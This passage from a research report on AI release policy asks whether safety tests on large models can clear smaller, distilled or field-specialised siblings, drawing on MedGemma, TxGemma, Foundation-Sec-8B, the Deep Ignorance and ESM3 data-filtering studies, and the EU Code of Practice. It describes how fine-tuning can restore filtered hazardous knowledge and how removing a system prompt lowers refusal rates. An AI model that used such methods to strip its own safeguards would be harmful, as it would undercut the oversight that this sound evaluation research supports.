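The 70B Llama student fits the formula on GPQA Diamond, where it scores 65.2, between the starting model's 50.5 and R1's 71.5. The allowance ε is for tasks that need both the starting model's knowledge and the teacher's reasoning. Planning a laboratory procedure might be one, but nobody has measured ε for such a task. A larger sibling that hasn't learned from the teacher does not belong in the formula.

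An open-weight model's safety margin also has to cover improvements from better teachers that appear after its release. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B six months before R1 existed, so no test at the time could have used R1 as the teacher.

The formula is hard to apply when the starting model and the teacher come from different developers, because their scores rarely come from the same test. For R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Meta had uplift studies of an earlier 70B model, while DeepSeek's safety tests of R1 measured how often it gave unsafe answers, so there was no way to tell which result was higher. Developers who distil across companies should therefore run the dangerous-capability tests on the student itself. If the teacher is above a threshold, they should assume that the student may be too until those tests show otherwise.

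## Gemma and Llama derivatives trained for medicine and cybersecurity

DeepSeek's training mainly improved its small models' reasoning. Other developers train a small model for one field, where it could then outperform the large general model whose tests cleared the family. Google has trained Gemma models for medicine (MedGemma) and drug development (TxGemma), and Cisco has trained Llama 3.1 8B for cybersecurity (Foundation-Sec-8B).

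These models have legitimate uses, and their benchmarks cover medical exams, X-rays, drug properties and software weaknesses rather than weapons or attacks. The scores still show that a small model trained for a field often beats the largest general model on narrow tasks close to that training, though usually not on broad knowledge or multi-step reasoning.

### MedGemma: ahead on images, behind on exams

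Google released MedGemma in 2025, based on Gemma 3 4B and 27B. *MedGemma Technical Report* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. For text, Google trained MedGemma to imitate a large teacher model's answers to almost 200,000 medical questions, mostly from exams, and another 200,000 synthetic ones. For images, Google first fine-tuned the vision encoder, which converts images into a form the language model can use, on more than 33 million pairs of medical images and text. It then continued pretraining the language model with medical images mixed in, and finished with reinforcement learning.

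The scores below for the 27B specialist come from *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which tested a version that reads images as well as text.

| Test | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 4B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US medical licensing questions) | 50.7 | 74.9 | 64.4 | 85.3 |
| MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) | 45.4 | 62.6 | 55.7 | 70.2 |
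| MedXpertQA, text (harder questions, not used in training) | 11.6 | 15.7 | 14.2 | 21.8 |
| Pathology images | 37.1 | 42.2 | 69.8 | 71.6 |
| Skin conditions | 52.5 | 66.9 | 71.8 | 71.7 |
| Retinal disease | 14.4 | 20.3 | 64.9 | 75.3 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 32.6 | 26.2 | 48.1 | 49.9 |
| Chest X-rays (CXR14) | 32.0 | 31.4 | 50.1 | 45.3 |

The untouched 27B beat the 4B specialist on all three text tests and lost to it on all five image tests. This is partly because the original Gemma 3 4B and 27B use the same vision encoder, so the larger model gets no better information from an image. Google improved the encoder for the specialist, and the 27B's extra parameters couldn't make up for that. Exam questions depend more on stored knowledge and reasoning, where size helps. On MedXpertQA, which combined images with difficult reasoning, the untouched 27B was ahead again, 29.8 to 24.4.

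A stronger general model, like the one Google's rule for Gemma 3 relied on, wouldn't have been a reliable reference either. MedGemma 4B beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on pathology images (69.8 to 42.7) and retinal disease (64.9 to 27.7), though Gemini was far ahead on MedQA, at 92.6.

The 27B specialist is a much better reference, but across nine tests of image classification and question answering, it led the 4B specialist on only four and trailed on five. Its largest deficit was 4.8 points, on the CXR14 X-rays. A developer who used the 27B specialist to clear the 4B would therefore need a margin of at least five points on tasks like these.

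### TxGemma: the same training at three sizes

In *TxGemma*, Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2 at 2B, 9B and 27B on about 7 million examples from 66 drug-development datasets. A typical task is to predict whether a given molecule can cross from the blood into the brain. They trained each size on 67 billion tokens, or 12 passes over the data.

TxGemma is the cleanest test here of whether larger models still outperform smaller ones after further training, because all three sizes had the same training. Across the 66 tasks, the 27B outperformed the 9B (p = 0.013) and the 9B outperformed the 2B (p = 0.048). Each size also outperformed the Gemma 2 model it started from (p < 10^−10).

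But size sometimes made little difference. On the blood-brain question, the 27B was right 86.9% of the time and the 9B 84.7%. Training mattered much more. Google's chat version of the 27B was about 11% worse on these tasks than the version trained only for prediction, but still beat the original Gemma 2 27B by a median of 30%. So the 9B specialist very likely beats the original 27B on most of these tasks, and Google ran its 2024 hacking, persuasion and self-proliferation tests on the original 27B.

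Specialising also made TxGemma worse at other tasks. Its 27B prediction model scored 53.6% on MMLU, compared with 75.4% for Gemma 2 27B. The chat version, whose training was 70% general data, scored 73.9%. It is therefore safer to extend a base model's clearance to a specialised model in domains that the new training didn't cover. Nothing suggests that training on drug data made TxGemma better at hacking, so Gemma 2's hacking result should still apply. Google's finding that Gemma 2 had little knowledge of chemical and biological weapons may not hold for TxGemma, because the new training is closer to that domain.

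### Foundation-Sec-8B: one task mastered

*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes filtering 4 terabytes of raw web data down to about 5.1 billion tokens of cybersecurity text, then continuing the pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B on that text. One pass takes about 2.4 × 10^20 operations. Under the assumptions used earlier for DeepSeek's students, that is about 170 hours on one H100 chip, or $340. Collecting and cleaning the data must have cost far more.

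Cisco made a chat version in August 2025 and a reasoning version in January 2026. Yang, Li and colleagues (*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, 2026) trained the reasoning version on two million synthetic examples generated with Gemini 2.5 Flash, then used reinforcement learning. They compared it with 18 other models on ten security tests, six of which appear below. Primus 70B is another group's security model, also from the Llama family.

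| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | Primus 70B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying software weaknesses | 53.1 | 68.4 | 75.3 | 66.4 | 72.8 |
| The same task with recent vulnerabilities | 47.3 | 60.7 | 70.4 | 61.3 | 70.1 |
| Rating severity | 81.1 | 84.1 | 85.6 | 23.9 | 90.3 |
| Threat-intelligence questions | 60.7 | 69.2 | 69.1 | 70.5 | 81.9 |
| Multi-step threat reasoning | 33.5 | 50.7 | 41.1 | 48.5 | 64.3 |
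| General security knowledge (SecBench) | 74.9 | 84.2 | 72.5 | 83.0 | 88.8 |

The 8B specialist beat every other model at classifying weaknesses, or matching a reported vulnerability to an entry in a standard catalogue. Defenders do this routinely, and it is very different from breaking into a system. On the 3,000-question version of the test with recent vulnerabilities, the specialist led Llama 3.3 70B by almost eight standard errors. But it trailed the 70B on seven of the ten tests, including multi-step reasoning and all the tests of general security knowledge.

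The recent questions matter because specialist models may have been trained on the older ones. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) checked several public training sets for leaked test questions. One set, made for the Primus models, overlapped with 75% to 92% of the older classification test, depending on the detection method.

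Differences in elicitation explain part of the apparent reversal. When Kassianik and colleagues gave the base models five worked examples, Foundation-Sec-8B scored 72.0 on the older classification test and Llama 3.1 70B scored 70.9, a tie within the margin of error. When Weerawardhena and colleagues compared the chat versions, Foundation-Sec-8B led 69.2 to 62.3, mostly because the 70B scored 8.6 points lower than its base version had. A tester who tried only the chat version would have underestimated the 70B. The 2026 reasoning model scored 75.3, above both of the 70B's scores, so the reversal was probably real by then.

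Cisco's comparisons don't include Llama 3.1 405B, the model Meta used in its hacking study with human participants. The 8B specialist matched GPT-5 at classifying weaknesses, so it would probably beat the 405B model on that test, but it would probably lose on most of the others.

### Which large model can set the limit

With b for a model's score before training and g for its gain, as before, a small specialist S overtakes the untouched large model L if

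g(S) > b(L) − b(S).

If L gets the same field training, the condition is the one from gpt-oss:

g(S) > b(L) − b(S) + g(L).

For MedGemma on pathology images, the 27B scored 5.1 points higher than the 4B before medical training. The 4B then gained 32.7 points, enough to pass the original 27B and meet the first condition. It did not meet the second, because the 27B gained 29.4 points and the 4B would have needed to gain more than 34.5 to overtake it. On MedQA, the 27B started 24.2 points ahead and the 4B gained only 13.7, so neither condition held.

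Even a thorough test of a large model that has had no field training leaves out g(S), so it can't set a limit for a specialist. It gives the right answer only when L starts so far ahead that no realistic training would close the gap. A better approach is to test a large model after field training, as OpenAI did with its adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b.

That approach still depends on what data the tester uses. MedGemma 1.5, a 4B model from 2026, was trained on new data that the 27B specialist from 2025 mostly lacked, including about 168,000 MRI studies, 283,000 CT studies and 336,000 whole pathology slides. It also learned from extra teacher models that Google had trained on CT, MRI and pathology data. It identified conditions in MRI scans with 64.7% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for the 27B specialist and 50.5% for the original Gemma 3 27B. Guessing would give 50%. Its descriptions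 of pathology slides scored 49.4 for similarity to pathologists' reports, compared with 4.1 for the 27B specialist's.

So the 27B specialist's score was not an upper limit for a model with better training data and less than a sixth of the parameters. Primus 70B would fail as a reference for Foundation-Sec-8B for a similar reason. It was trained on different security data and scored about nine points lower than the 8B model on both classification tests. Its very low severity score also suggests that something went wrong in its training or testing.

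Testers can't easily match the data and effort that others could bring to an open-weight model, but they don't have to match everyone. Few people outside a large company could assemble Google's collection of medical scans, while much of Cisco's security text came from the public web.

Publishing a specialized model can also reduce the data others need for further fine-tuning. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 27B and TxGemma 27B to predict serious side effects in clinical trials from a drug's structure. TxGemma matched Gemma 2 with less than a tenth of the new training data. An estimate of what users could achieve with Gemma 2 and a small dataset would therefore be too low for users who start from TxGemma.

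### Do large models gain more from the same training?

The evidence is mixed on whether large models always gain at least as much as small ones, and the answer depends partly on how one measures a gain. If they always did, the second condition could never hold where L starts ahead, and a large model with the right field training would always be a safe reference.

| MedGemma's improvement over Gemma 3 | 4B, points | 27B, points | 4B, share of errors removed | 27B, share of errors removed |
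|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 13.7 | 10.4 | 28% | 41% |
| MedMCQA | 10.3 | 7.6 | 19% | 20% |
| MedXpertQA, text | 2.6 | 6.1 | 3% | 7% |

The 4B gained more points on the two exams whose practice questions were in the training data, but the 27B, which started with fewer mistakes, removed a larger share of them. On the harder, unfamiliar questions of MedXpertQA, the 27B both gained more points and removed a larger share of its mistakes. These results fit the idea that large models learn more from the same data and apply it better to new problems, although two sizes of one model are weak evidence for a general rule. TxGemma's results agree to the extent that the larger models were still ahead after training.

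The security models provide some evidence in the other direction. The Primus group's 8B model scored 13 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B at classifying weaknesses, while Primus 70B scored two points lower than Llama 3.3 70B. But those two 70B models have different starting points, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the security training. Field training can also leave scores almost unchanged at either size. WhiteRabbitNeo, a family tuned for offensive security, has 8B and 70B versions based on Llama 3.1. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, neither version differed from its base model by more than 0.6 points on any of four benchmarks.

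Developers set clearance thresholds in points, so points matter more for clearance than the share of errors removed. Measured in points, a small model can catch up on familiar exam questions, but the 4B's extra 3.3 points on MedQA fall far short of the 24 it needed.

### The distance to frontier models

The cybersecurity results vary widely by task. The 8B specialist closed the entire gap between Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5 in classifying weaknesses, about 40% of it on threat-intelligence questions, and 25% in multi-step reasoning. On SecBench it fell further behind. OpenAI has released much stronger models since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so these percentages overstate how much of today's gap the specialist closes.

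In medicine, MedGemma has fallen further behind leading general models on hard text questions. MedGemma 4B scored 14.2 on MedXpertQA in 2025, when the best model in Google's comparison, OpenAI's o3, scored 54.6. In 2026 MedGemma 1.5 scored 16.4 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 78.2. On MRI scans, however, the small MedGemma 1.5 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 64.7% to 55.5%. Neither test measures the biology that matters for weapons. The hard steps in making a weapon, such as working out why an experiment failed, probably have more in common with MedXpertQA than with recognising a condition in a scan.

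Small specialist models also struggle with multi-step tasks. In a simulated clinic where the model had to question a patient, order tests and reach a diagnosis, Google found that Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B had trouble following the instructions. MedGemma 27B reached the right diagnosis in 56.2% of one set of cases, compared with 50.7% for Gemma 3 27B.

The two kinds of model can also be combined. Wang and colleagues built an agent in which Gemini could use 18 tools, including TxGemma and literature search. On 1,001 questions about choosing promising drug molecules, the agent scored 9.4 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro alone and 7.1 points higher than Gemini 2.0 Pro, but only 0.7 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the tools added less as the general model improved. Testing each model separately would have missed the gains over the two older models, though the search tools may explain part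 of those gains.

### What the developers tested for danger

Google cleared the Gemma models and then trained these derivatives itself, so it was well placed to check whether the clearance still held. Wang and colleagues mention "assurance evaluations", like those for Gemma 3, of whether TxGemma follows Google's safety policies, but they give no results. The main texts of *MedGemma Technical Report* and *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* describe no dangerous-capability tests.

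Google should have repeated Gemma 3's easy tests of biological and chemical hazard knowledge on MedGemma, since the same reasons for testing apply. It would probably have found little. MedGemma 4B rose from 42.8 to 53.0 on MMLU's virology questions, slightly above the original Gemma 3 27B's 51.2, but fell from 77.8 to 70.8 in college biology. Its virology lead over the 27B amounts to about three questions, and o3 scored only 56.0 on the same set, so that test can't distinguish a small model from a far stronger one.

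Google had already trained a 27B specialist in each family, so it could have run its chemistry and biology tests on those models and used the results to clear the smaller specialists. That would have kept most of the savings from testing one size while measuring the effect of the new training. MedGemma 1.5 would have needed its own tests, because it had no larger version trained on the same data.

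Cisco tested whether its models refuse harmful requests but reports no test of whether they could help carry out an attack. The reasoning model responded safely to 93% of 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set, with Cisco's recommended system prompt (instructions included in every conversation) and to 54% without it. Llama 3.1 8B responded safely to 63%. Anyone who downloads the weights can delete the system prompt, so the 54% figure is more relevant to misuse.

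Kassianik and colleagues argue that serious attackers can already afford to train their own models, while defenders lack good open ones. That is a reasonable case for releasing Foundation-Sec-8B, and the model's weak multi-step reasoning makes it an unlikely tool for attackers. But the argument is about who benefits from the model and doesn't establish what it can do. Meta's tests don't establish this either, because they came before the security training. Running the automated hacking challenges that Google had used on Gemma 2 would have shown directly whether that training made the model better at breaking into systems.

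## Deep Ignorance and ESM3: models trained on different data

Google and Cisco made small models better in one field by adding data. Developers can also keep a model from learning about a field by removing chosen material before training starts, which is called pretraining data filtering. If a developer filters the data for one size in a family but not for another, a smaller model may contain more information about a hazard than a larger one.

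### The same model with and without hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the same architecture and 550 billion tokens of training text. For some models, they first removed documents related to hazardous biology, then repeated a little of the remaining text to keep the total equal. Differences in the models' scores should therefore come almost entirely from the data.

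The filter first searched each training document for key terms that Llama 3.3 70B had drawn from 24,453 relevant documents. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then checked the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

The stronger version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the list flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase with more specialised text. When the weaker version ran the classifier on the flagged documents from the final phase, nearly half passed, so much of what the stronger version removed was probably harmless.

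Deep Ignorance measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge related to biological threats. A model can score 46% on it by always choosing the longest answer, so the paper also introduced two stricter versions. One leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and the other has the model rate each answer without seeing the alternatives.

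On the version without visible answer choices, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they scored above chance but below the unfiltered model. Deep Ignorance reports no overall loss on tests of non-biological knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

The unfiltered model was also weak. The researchers stopped training once it passed 50% on the public version of WMDP-Bio, only a few points above the score from always picking the longest answer. The study is good evidence that filtering can keep hazardous knowledge out of a modest model, but weaker evidence that it would work on a model capable enough to infer the missing facts from related material.

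### How well the ignorance lasts

Anyone can train an open-weight model on the material its developer removed. Deep Ignorance fine-tuned its filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology text related to the filtered topics. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best existing methods, which developers apply after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of hazardous text.

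The attack was small in absolute terms, as the researchers acknowledge. It took 17 hours on two chips, or about $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. If the removed documents were of average length, the stronger filter removed about 42 billion tokens from the main part of training, and the attack put back less than 1% of that. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be a bigger obstacle for attackers than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. They don't know how much data a determined attacker would need.

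Filtering also does little if the user supplies the missing information. Deep Ignorance tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, asked with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even with the abstract, but no defence worked against fine-tuning combined with the abstract. A user who can find the right document may not need the model much, though the model could still help a novice by explaining a difficult paper.

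Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model can be toxic without knowing any particular fact. Bengio and colleagues likewise judge filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

### Does filtering work on larger models?

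*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) suggests that filtering works better as models grow. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models scored around chance on MedQA and MedMCQA, the exams on which Google's medical training had improved Gemma, and they showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

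Rathi and Radford measured how well each filtered model predicted medical text, then estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. The largest filtered models used about 30 times as much computing as their unfiltered equivalents with document filtering, and over 7,000 times as much with token filtering. Both ratios were smaller for smaller models.

These figures can be turned into a rough comparison of sizes. Rathi and Radford increased the training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so computing grew with the square of model size. If filtering reduces efficiency by a factor of k, a filtered model with N parameters knows about as much of the filtered subject as an unfiltered one with

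N / √k

parameters. With k at 30, the 1.8B model matches an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters. With k at 7,000, it matches one of about 21 million. That is smaller than any model they trained, so the second figure depends on extrapolation.

Based on the first figure, an unfiltered model would have more medical knowledge than a filtered model five times its size. The exact ratio would differ in commercial families because their developers often train small models on far more text than this rule implies.

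The models in both studies are far smaller than Llama 3.1 405B and the other large models that developers use as references. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. They might learn a subject from a few documents that a filter missed, or piece it together from documents that are harmless on their own.

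### ESM3: a small model released without the sensitive data

ESM3 is a family of models trained on protein sequences, structures and descriptions of function rather than ordinary text. The models can predict or design new proteins. EvolutionaryScale's launch post, *ESM3*, reports that the larger models solve harder design problems. The family has versions with about 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters, but EvolutionaryScale published weights only for a 1.4B version, ESM3-open, and offered the others through its own servers.

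In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes and colleagues (2025) describe how they filtered the training data for ESM3-open. They listed proteins unique to viruses and proteins from organisms on the US government's list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. They then removed the 10.6 million training sequences that closely resembled any of these proteins. These sequences made up roughly 0.4% of the natural proteins used for the family, a far smaller share than the 8% to 9% of documents that the stronger *Deep Ignorance* filter removed. They also deleted 14% of the keywords that users can put in prompts, because those keywords related to viruses or toxins.

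The effect of data filtering was measured by comparing ESM3-open with an unfiltered 1.4B model that had the same amount of training. One test scores how well a model ranks the effects of mutations, where a correlation of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

| Test | Unfiltered 1.4B | ESM3-open |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations, viral proteins (28 datasets) | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Effects of mutations, other proteins (189 datasets) | 0.46 | 0.45 |
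| Predicting the structure of viral proteins | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The filter reduced the viral mutation score to about the level of a simple table of how often one amino acid replaces another, and hardly affected scores for other proteins. But the score for viral structures fell only slightly, so a model can apparently apply much of what it learned from other proteins to those missing from its training data. A developer who reported only the mutation result would make the filter look more thorough than it was.

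For viral proteins, then, ESM3-open is probably safer than its size alone suggests. General ability in the family rises with size. On one standard test of structure prediction, ESM3-open scored 0.80, the 7B model 0.85 and the 98B model 0.88. Hayes and colleagues leave the two larger models out of their comparison of viral scores and describe the filter only for ESM3-open, so its results can't show that the larger models are safe. EvolutionaryScale didn't need a result from the 98B model to release ESM3-open, because it tested ESM3-open directly and gave outside experts access to it. The experts unanimously supported the release.

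ESM3's data filter may not withstand further training as well as the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning can quickly restore excluded knowledge in some biological models.

Several of ESM3's developers also worked on ESMC, a newer family of protein models. Biohub released ESMC openly in May 2026, including a version with 6 billion parameters. *A world model of protein biology* (Biohub, 2026) describes pre-release risk assessments and tests on tasks relevant to misuse, but doesn't mention whether Biohub removed hazardous sequences from the training data. Biohub blocks certain keywords and sequences on its own platform, but this doesn't affect downloaded copies. ESM3-open's results would be a poor basis for clearing the 6-billion-parameter ESMC model, since it is over four times larger and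 may have learned from data that ESM3-open lacked.

### Filtered and unfiltered siblings

Suppose a developer has a large model L and a smaller sibling S, and tests only L against a threshold of 60 in some field. Without filtering, L would score 70 and S would score 62. With the same filter applied to both, L would score 35 and S would score 32.

| Training data | L's score | S's score | What L's result implies for S |
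|---|---|---|---|
| Both filtered | 35 | 32 | Clears S, correctly |
| L filtered, S unfiltered | 35 | 62 | Clears S, wrongly |
| L unfiltered, S filtered | 70 | 32 | Can't clear S, which would pass its own test |
| Neither filtered | 70 | 62 | Can't clear S, which would fail its own test |

If only L is filtered, it scores a seemingly comfortable 25 points below the threshold, but S scores 27 points higher than L (the ε in the earlier formula), which puts S two points above the threshold. Clearing S based on L's score would therefore be wrong even if the testers had brought out everything L could do. An unfiltered S outscores a filtered L whenever the filter lowers L's score by more than the lead L would otherwise have had, which here is only eight points.

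Testing L more thoroughly might not reveal the mistake. If the filter holds up well, adversarial fine-tuning might raise L's score only from 35 to 40, which would look reassuring. But a filter that works better on L makes L a worse reference for a sibling trained without the filter. Giving L the relevant documents during the test would help somewhat. Filtering doesn't stop a model from using what is in its prompt, so L should then be able to use its greater general ability. The unfiltered S could still do better than L on anything the documents leave out.

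If both models' training data went through the same filter, the larger model is more likely to be the more capable one. Rathi and Radford found that filtered models still improved in the filtered field as they grew, though more slowly than unfiltered ones. L should therefore stay ahead of S, but by less than usual. If larger models do learn more from whatever the filter misses, testing L would overestimate S's capability, which is safer than underestimating it.

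A developer could unintentionally train models in the same family on different data. It might build a better filter and apply it only to the next large model, or train a small model later on a new data mix, as Meta did with Llama 3.2. It might also filter a small model's training data but distil the model from an unfiltered large one, whose answers could put back some of what the filter took out.

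### What a developer would have to disclose

At a minimum, a release document should state whether every size was trained on the same data with the same filter. OpenAI's filter for hazardous data in gpt-oss supports extending the 120b's results to the 20b only if it covered both. To judge how much a filter matters, a reader would also need to know:

- which subjects the developer filtered, by what method, and how much it removed
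- whether the filter covered later stages of training too, including text written by other models
- how each size scored on the same short test of hazardous knowledge, with an unfiltered model for comparison if the developer has one

The scores matter most, because a developer can describe a filter accurately without knowing whether it worked. Developers can publish the scores without revealing anything dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, published their method, models and results but withheld the documents they had filtered out.

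In 2025 they found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful data, but none said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. Some newer documents are no more useful. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and defers detection tailored to "individual harms" to future training. A reader can't tell from this whether Beam had less exposure to hazardous biology than any other model.

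EvolutionaryScale disclosed much more, but its model card could still mislead someone comparing model sizes. *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* states that the developers removed viral data and some proteins from listed organisms. It also gives the training set as 2.78 billion natural proteins, the same figure that EvolutionaryScale gives for the whole family. In Hayes and colleagues' breakdown, that total includes 203 million antibody sequences, which they left out of ESM3-open, so the card appears to describe the family's data instead of the small model's. Antibodies have little to do with the hazard here, but the same error with a hazardous category would hide a difference in training data that readers need to know about.

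## The EU Code of Practice: "similarly safe or safer" models

Meta, Google and OpenAI each decided for themselves when one model's results could clear another, and usually explained the decision in a sentence or two. The European Union has a more detailed rule. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets conditions under which a developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The developer can then skip independent testing of the new model and some of the reporting.

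The Code was published on 10 July 2025 and is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains this rule, and Meta is not listed as a signatory. The chapter applies only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which broadly means the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

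### What counts as a safe reference model

Every signatory must consider four risks: CBRN weapons, large-scale hacking, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation. The rule applies to each risk separately, so a small model might qualify as "similarly safe or safer" on biological risk but not on hacking.

A model can be a "safe reference model" for a given risk if it meets all of these conditions:

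- It was on the market before the Code came out, or else it has completed the Code's full risk assessment, the developer has found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office (the Commission body that supervises these models) has received the report.
- The developer knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, propensities (tendencies, such as deceiving people), affordances (such as the tools it can use) and safeguards.
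- The developer has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The Code assumes that developers know enough about their own models to use them for comparison. They can also use another company's model if they have everything they would need to assess it fully, including the weights. That normally rules out a competitor's closed model. An open-weight model might qualify, but downloading the weights doesn't reveal what the model was trained on.

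The allowance for older models is a weak point because the Code requires no evidence that a model released before July 2025 is safe. The developer only has to lack reasonable grounds for concern, and it will have few if nobody tested the model carefully.

Under the Code, a model above a capability threshold can also be a safe reference if its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. A pure inability argument doesn't allow this. A smaller model could qualify by comparison with that reference, but only if its own safeguards are good enough too. It would have been hard to use Claude Opus 4.1 as the reference for Claude Haiku 4.5 in biology, because Anthropic released Haiku with lighter safeguards.

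### What the new model has to show

To count as similarly safe or safer for that risk, the new model has to meet three more conditions:

- **Risk scenarios.** After identifying the new model's risks, the developer doesn't reasonably foresee a materially different way for the harm to happen.
- **Benchmarks.** On relevant "light-weight" benchmarks that are at least state of the art, the new model's scores are all equal to or below the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer can disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
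- **Known differences.** The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

Let R be the reference model, S the new one, and e_i(m) model m's score on benchmark i. The benchmark condition is then

e_i(S) ≤ e_i(R) + η for every i,

where η is the negligible error. "Every" makes this much stricter than comparing averages. If two models were equally capable and their scores differed only by chance, S would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of not scoring higher on any of ten independent benchmarks with η at zero. Some tolerance is necessary, or the rule would reject almost every close sibling.

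But the Code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, including measurement error. With m_i for that margin, a cautious developer would want

e_i(S) + m_i ≤ e_i(R) for every i.

The tolerance η makes it easier for the new model to pass, while the margin m_i makes it harder. The two are compatible if η covers trivial differences on precise tests and m_i grows as the tests get noisier. The Code gives no number for either, so a developer could pass or fail the same model depending on which clause it emphasised.

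The Code also doesn't settle how hard testers must try to bring out each model's abilities. Testers must run the benchmarks under the same measure that governs full evaluations, and the Code's appendix calls for elicitation at least as good as that of realistic attackers. For open weights, this would seem to include adversarial fine-tuning of both models. A developer could reply that "light-weight" benchmarks require less effort. The stricter reading makes more sense, because fine-tuning can change which model scores higher.

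### Duties that fall away and duties that stay

| Duty | Effect of "similarly safe or safer" status |
|---|---|
| Independent external evaluation before release | Waived for the risk in question |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Waived for the risk in question |
| Updated report to the AI Office every six months, for a developer's most capable models | Waived if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
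| Published summary of the model's safety report | Waived |
| Published summary of the company's safety framework | Waived if all the company's models qualify |

The Code does not specify whether a model must qualify as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk before its developer can skip publishing a summary of its report. The model should have to qualify for every risk, since the summary covers them all.

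The list doesn't include the developer's own testing. A signatory must still identify the new model's risks, run state-of-the-art evaluations, estimate the risks and decide whether they are acceptable. It must also apply safeguards, keep records, report serious incidents and send the AI Office a report on the model. Under the preamble, signatories need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate, but the operative text has no exemption that would let them report no weapons or hacking tests on a systemic-risk model. Meta reported none for Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. The Code therefore formalises only part of the practice, using the comparison mainly to excuse developers from outside scrutiny.

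A separate exemption relies on a much cruder version of the same inference. The Code doesn't require signatories to protect a model against theft if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one open-weight model. It doesn't define "inferior" or require a comparison in each dangerous domain, so a model that is worse than an open one overall but better at hacking could arguably go unprotected.

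### Who decides, and what happens if the reference fails

The developer decides whether its model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, and it doesn't need approval before release. It has to justify the decision in its report to the AI Office, covering the conditions for both models. It normally has to give the AI Office access to the report by the release date. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, with an interim report in the meantime. The interim report has to explain why the risks are acceptable but doesn't have to include the detailed justification for the comparison. For an open-weight model, the AI Office might first see that justification three weeks after people started downloading the weights.

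A reference model can lose its status if, for example, a serious incident or a better test shows that it is more dangerous than its developer thought. The developer then has six months to find another safe reference model or complete everything it had skipped for the new model. That is a long time if the new model is dangerous, but the developer must still add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the new model if it finds that model's own risks unacceptable.

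The conditions don't clearly stop a developer from using one similarly safe model as the reference for the next. Small increases could then add up. Google's framework prevents this by comparing each new version with the last fully assessed one.

### Applying the conditions to three releases

The following exercise uses published scores and is not a legal finding. It assumes the chapter applies to each release, which is doubtful for two of them. By the usual estimate, training Llama 3.2 1B took about 7 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the Act's threshold. OpenAI's reported chip-hours suggest about 3 × 10^23 for gpt-oss-20b and 3 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120b, assuming typical efficiency. These estimates leave out the computing used for teacher models and synthetic data, which might count toward the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

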